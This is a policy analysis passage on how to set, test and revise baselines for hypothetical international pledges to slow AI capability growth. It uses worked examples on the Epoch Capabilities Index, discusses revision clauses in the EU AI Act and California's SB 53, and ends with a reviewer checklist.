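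Who calculates the baseline also matters. Under newer rules for forest credits, independent data providers set the baseline for a whole region, which Swinfield and colleagues call a substantial improvement. But the average baseline will still be too high if regions join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall, or clear more forest while they wait to join. States could do the same with AI by signing a pledge just before an expected slowdown, or by rushing large training runs into the reference period.

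Gaming is a greater concern for AI baselines than for climate baselines, because so few companies produce the data. A single country has little influence on world energy prices, but one developer could raise a threshold tied to the largest training run by training a single oversized model. A rule based on figures that only one company holds, such as Anthropic's redacted estimates of its algorithmic progress, would give that company discretion over the baseline. World chip sales are a better basis, because outsiders can repeat the calculation using chip designers' published accounts.

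## Revising a baseline: triggers, rules and a worked case

If the parties to a pledge wait for a break before discussing a revision, the states that gain from a looser limit will argue for one and the rest will resist. A revision rule is easier to agree on at the start, when nobody knows who will gain from it. The rule has to specify the indicator to watch, the band around the projected path, the number of readings outside the band that count as a break, the body that decides, and what happens to results already reported.

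### The parts of a revision rule

The choice of indicator affects how soon a break shows. When OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, both stood well above earlier models on the ECI, but METR's time horizons showed nothing unusual. In the data that Epoch AI used to look for breaks, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached almost 19 minutes in June, and at the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, the expected horizon for September was 25 minutes. Even GPT-5, at 137 minutes in August 2025, had a confidence interval of 67 to 271 minutes, which included the 80 minutes that the old trend predicted.

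The band has to allow for errors in each score, the scatter of models around the line and doubt about the line itself. Epoch AI refits its ECI trend to 500 resampled versions of the data, adds the usual scatter, and keeps the range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. For models without reasoning training, the band in September 2024 ran from about 127 to 138, or 5 points either side of the line. A narrower band causes more false alarms, while a wider one delays the revision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "evidence dilemma" for AI law as a whole, where acting early can entrench ineffective policies and acting late can leave society exposed to serious risks.

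One reading outside the band is weak evidence of a trend break. Even when the trend holds, about one reading in ten falls outside a 90% band by chance, so over eight independent readings the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the rule requires two readings in a row on the same side, the chance falls to about 3%. Readings are independent only if each comes from a new model. A lucky top score stays the record until another model beats it, so a rule that checks the record every quarter could count the same fluke twice.

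A statistics office or a research institute can do the calculation and announce that the trigger has fired, because anyone can check the result. The parties, or a panel they appointed beforehand, then decide on anything the rule leaves open. Separating these steps helps because a government that controls both can delay a revision that would tighten its own limit.

Finally, the rule has to specify whether reviewers recompute past verdicts on the new baseline. Epoch AI's notes on the 2024 break offer a small example of good practice. After outside feedback on how it joined the two trend lines, Epoch changed the method and published the effect. The date of the break moved by one day and the slopes by about 0.1 points a year. Reviewers of a pledge can likewise leave the old verdict on record and publish the new one beside it.

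### Revision clauses in existing rules

The European Union has the strongest power of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and extends it automatically unless one of those two bodies objects. The Commission must report on the delegation by about November 2028.

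The consolidated text still gave 10²⁵ in July 2026, so the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold by then. Lawmakers also did not change the figure when they amended the Act that month. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned.

Article 51(3) names a body that decides but has no band, count or date. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, without specifying whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more ordinary models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the duty is meant for the frontier. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, made a similar point about California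 in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). A threshold can cover models that turn out to be harmless, miss models that matter, or do both. LawAI also warned that updating mechanisms tend to drop out of bills unless somebody champions them.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict because developers know their planned training compute in advance but outsiders often cannot check it, while outsiders can check a benchmark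 score only after training.

Most of the duties apply only to a company that has both more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology, so it covers the extra training of reasoning models. However, it does not account for efficiency gains, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro used only about a tenth of the threshold compute.

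The department can only advise the Legislature, which would have to change the law. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed by August. Meanwhile, on 18 November, an expert group that the governor had convened by executive order recommended state safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An annual date guarantees that somebody looks at the definitions, but a political response to incidents can come first.

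The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence every year. Its chair Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl issued an early update in October 2025 because AI was advancing much faster than an annual report could track, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. They could act on their own judgement because the report creates no legal duties. Revising a limit takes money or freedom from somebody, so it needs a firmer rule.

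### A pledge measured on the ECI

The ECI record can be used to work through a hypothetical pledge. In March 2024 the record was about 127, held by Claude 3 Opus. Suppose the governments of all the leading developers had then drawn a baseline rising 8 points a year, roughly the rate before the 2024 break, and pledged to keep growth a quarter lower, at 6 points a year. Two and a half years later, in September 2026, the record was about 167.

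The middle column keeps the original baseline. The right-hand column recalculates it at 15 points a year from the same starting point. The last row shows where the index would have ended if the governments had really cut growth by a quarter, from 40 points to 30.

| | Baseline at 8 points a year | Baseline at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for September 2026 | 147 | 164.5 |
| Limit under the pledge | 142 | 155.1 |
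| Index at 167, no effort | Missed by 25 points; growth 100% above baseline | Missed by 11.9 points; growth 7% above baseline |
| Index at 157, real cut of a quarter | Missed by 15 points; growth 50% above baseline | Missed by 1.9 points; growth 20% below baseline |

Against the original baseline, growth appears to have doubled despite the pledge. Against the recalculated one, growth was about normal and the pledge had no effect, which is correct because no pledge existed. The last row matters more to a government that keeps its word. Such a government fails badly against the original baseline but achieves a 20% cut against the recalculated one. It still falls just short because the frontier grew by 16 points a year rather than 15.

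Neither baseline is exact. Epoch AI's 90% range for the rate after the break is 13 to 18 points a year, which puts the recalculated limit between 151 and 161. An index of 167 is above that whole range, but 157 falls within it, so reviewers should be able to return a verdict of "undecided". Otherwise, close cases will depend on how they round.

The original baseline looks more certain than this, but its conclusion is wrong. The range for the rate before the break is 6 to 11 points a year. Even at 11 points a year, the limit is only 147.6, and 157 exceeds that by more than 9 points. The range covers noise around the old trend but not the chance that the trend will end.

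Restating also changes the interim verdicts. By March 2025 the record had reached 142.7. A real cut of a quarter in that first year would have brought it to about 138.8, nearly 6 points over a limit based on 8 points a year and half a point over one based on 15. A government that kept its promise will still be listed as having failed unless reviewers restate the first-year result.

### Testing a trigger on the same data

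On 12 September 2024, the March baseline was at 131.3. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1-preview 135.8, 5.4 and 4.5 points above it. Epoch AI reported the break around the end of December 2025. The table shows when several possible triggers would have fired.

| Trigger | Model that sets it off | Lead over the published break |
|---|---|---|
| One record more than 4 points above the baseline | o1-mini, September 2024 | 15 months |
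| One record above Epoch AI's 90% band for models without reasoning training | o1, December 2024 | 12 months |
| Two records in a row more than 4 points above the baseline | o1, December 2024 | 12 months |
| The same, with the two records from different companies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 9 months |

The quickest trigger is also the most likely to be set off by a fluke. Waiting for a second record adds three months. Requiring that record to come from another company adds three more, but it guards against mistaking one developer's lead for a change in the whole field.

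These lead times are optimistic, because nobody could have written the baseline in these units in March 2024. Epoch AI compiled the index later, partly from benchmark results that did not yet exist. The early scores are also uncertain, with a 90% range of 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus, the starting point.

The rate of 8 points a year also depends on the four uncertain records from before 2023. The slope up to Claude 3 Opus is about 9 points a year with those records, but an analyst who left them out would have had only the flat year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and drawn an almost level line.

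The starting date matters even more. The March 2024 baseline began at the end of that flat year, which made the next jump look large. If the parties had started from GPT-4's score of 126.2 in March 2023 and assumed the same 8 points a year, the baseline would have reached 138.2 when o1-mini came out, above that model's score. The single-record trigger would have fired in April 2025, when o3 passed the threshold by about a tenth of a point. A trigger requiring two records in a row would not have fired until GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, no sooner than Epoch AI reported the break. A trigger is an easy precaution, but how quickly it fires depends on luck with the starting point. Setting that point from an average of several years' scores would reduce the role of luck.

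A trigger must also lead to a new baseline, even though little data exists when it fires. The next table assumes the trigger fired on o1 in December 2024 and shows what different revisions would have projected for September 2026. "Rate so far" is the growth from the start of the baseline to o1, about 20 points a year.

| Revision | Projection for September 2026 | Error against 167 |
|---|---|---|
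| None | 147 | −20 |
| Restart from o1's score, keep 8 points a year | 156 | −11 |
| Restart from o1's score, use the rate so far | 176 | +9 |
| Restart from o1's score, use the midpoint of the two rates | 166 | −1 |
| Wait until September 2025, use the past year's growth of 13.4 | 163 | −4 |

The rate so far is too high because it treats a jump as steady growth. The midpoint was almost exactly right, but partly by chance, and a single case can't show that it usually will be. Every revision in the table was still at least 9 points closer than the unrevised baseline.

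A revision clause based on these results could be short:

> The indicator is the highest ECI score of any released model, using the September 2026 edition. If two consecutive records from different companies score more than 5 points above the baseline, the named institute publishes a notice within 30 days. From that date, the baseline restarts at the latest record and rises at the average of the old rate and the rate observed since the baseline began. Reviewers report earlier results against both baselines.

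The clause covers only scores above the baseline. Scores below it need a different rule.

### When progress slows for outside reasons

The flat year shows how easily a pledge can seem to work. Suppose governments had promised in March 2023 to keep ECI growth a quarter below a baseline of 8 points a year. By the end of February 2024 their limit would have been about 132, and the record was 126.5. Reviewers would have found growth 96% below the baseline, although nobody had tried to slow it.

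A two-sided trigger would have made this worse. With a 4-point band and checks of the record at fixed dates, it would have fired in September 2023, when the baseline had risen 4 points and the record had not moved. Revising to the midpoint rate of 4 points a year would then have lowered the projection for September 2026 from 154 to 138. A trigger that counted new records instead of dates would not have fired until April 2024, the month in which Epoch AI later placed the acceleration.

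A slowdown is also harder to interpret, even when it lasts. Suppose a baseline starts at 167 in September 2026 and rises 15 points a year, and governments pledge to keep growth a quarter lower. After two years the baseline is 197 and the limit is 189.5. If reinforcement learning yields less than developers hoped and growth falls to 8 points a year, the index reaches 183. The governments appear to have cut growth by 47% and kept their pledge with 6.5 points to spare. But if the baseline is recalculated at 8 points a year, the limit is 179 and they have missed it by 4 points.

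Reviewers cannot tell from the score of 183 alone which account is right. If the index rises faster than the baseline while the parties are trying to slow it, the baseline is too low, because their effort can only have pushed the index down. If it rises more slowly, either the pledge worked or progress slowed for other reasons. The parties should therefore never lower a baseline based on the index they have promised to restrain.

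Reviewers need evidence from something that the pledge does not affect. Falling world chip sales would support the explanation that outside factors kept the index under the limit, if the pledge does not cover chips. So would weaker results at developers that have not signed, though few of these are likely to be at the frontier. Records of cancelled or smaller training runs would support a claim that signatories made a real effort, provided an evaluator can see when and why a company cancelled or shrank them. Without either kind of evidence, reviewers should report that the index stayed under the limit and leave open how much the pledge contributed.

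### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can usually repair a stale baseline by recalculating it. An inflated one needs to be renegotiated, because it makes the headline promise look larger than it is. If outsiders can't reproduce the baseline, the reviewer shouldn't issue a verdict until the data are available.

| Problem | Sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Recent models fall on the same side of the path | Compare the last two records with the band, counting new models only |
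| Stale | The newest data point is more than a year old | Refit with current data; at 15 points a year, a year is more than the width of most ECI score ranges |
| Stale | The main source of progress has changed | Ask whether the indicator counts inference compute and post-training |
| Stale | A rule or an announced pause has taken effect since the baseline was drawn | Move its effect into business as usual |
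| Inflated | The assumed growth is faster than in any recent fitting window | Divide the likely true growth by the assumed growth; at 0.75 or less, a pledged cut of a quarter costs nothing |
| Inflated | The starting year was unusually high or low | Recompute from one year earlier and one year later |
| Inflated | The state raised its forecast but kept the same percentage | Convert both pledges into limits and compare those |
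| Inflated | Planned effort includes measures already decided | Count only what the pledge added |
| Unverifiable | Only the pledging party holds the data | Ask for an outside evaluator's figures, or change the indicator |
| Unverifiable | The baseline gives no fitting window, index edition or testing budget | Request all three and repeat the calculation |
| Unverifiable | Nobody outside the state can start a revision | Ask who decides, by what date and on which numbers |
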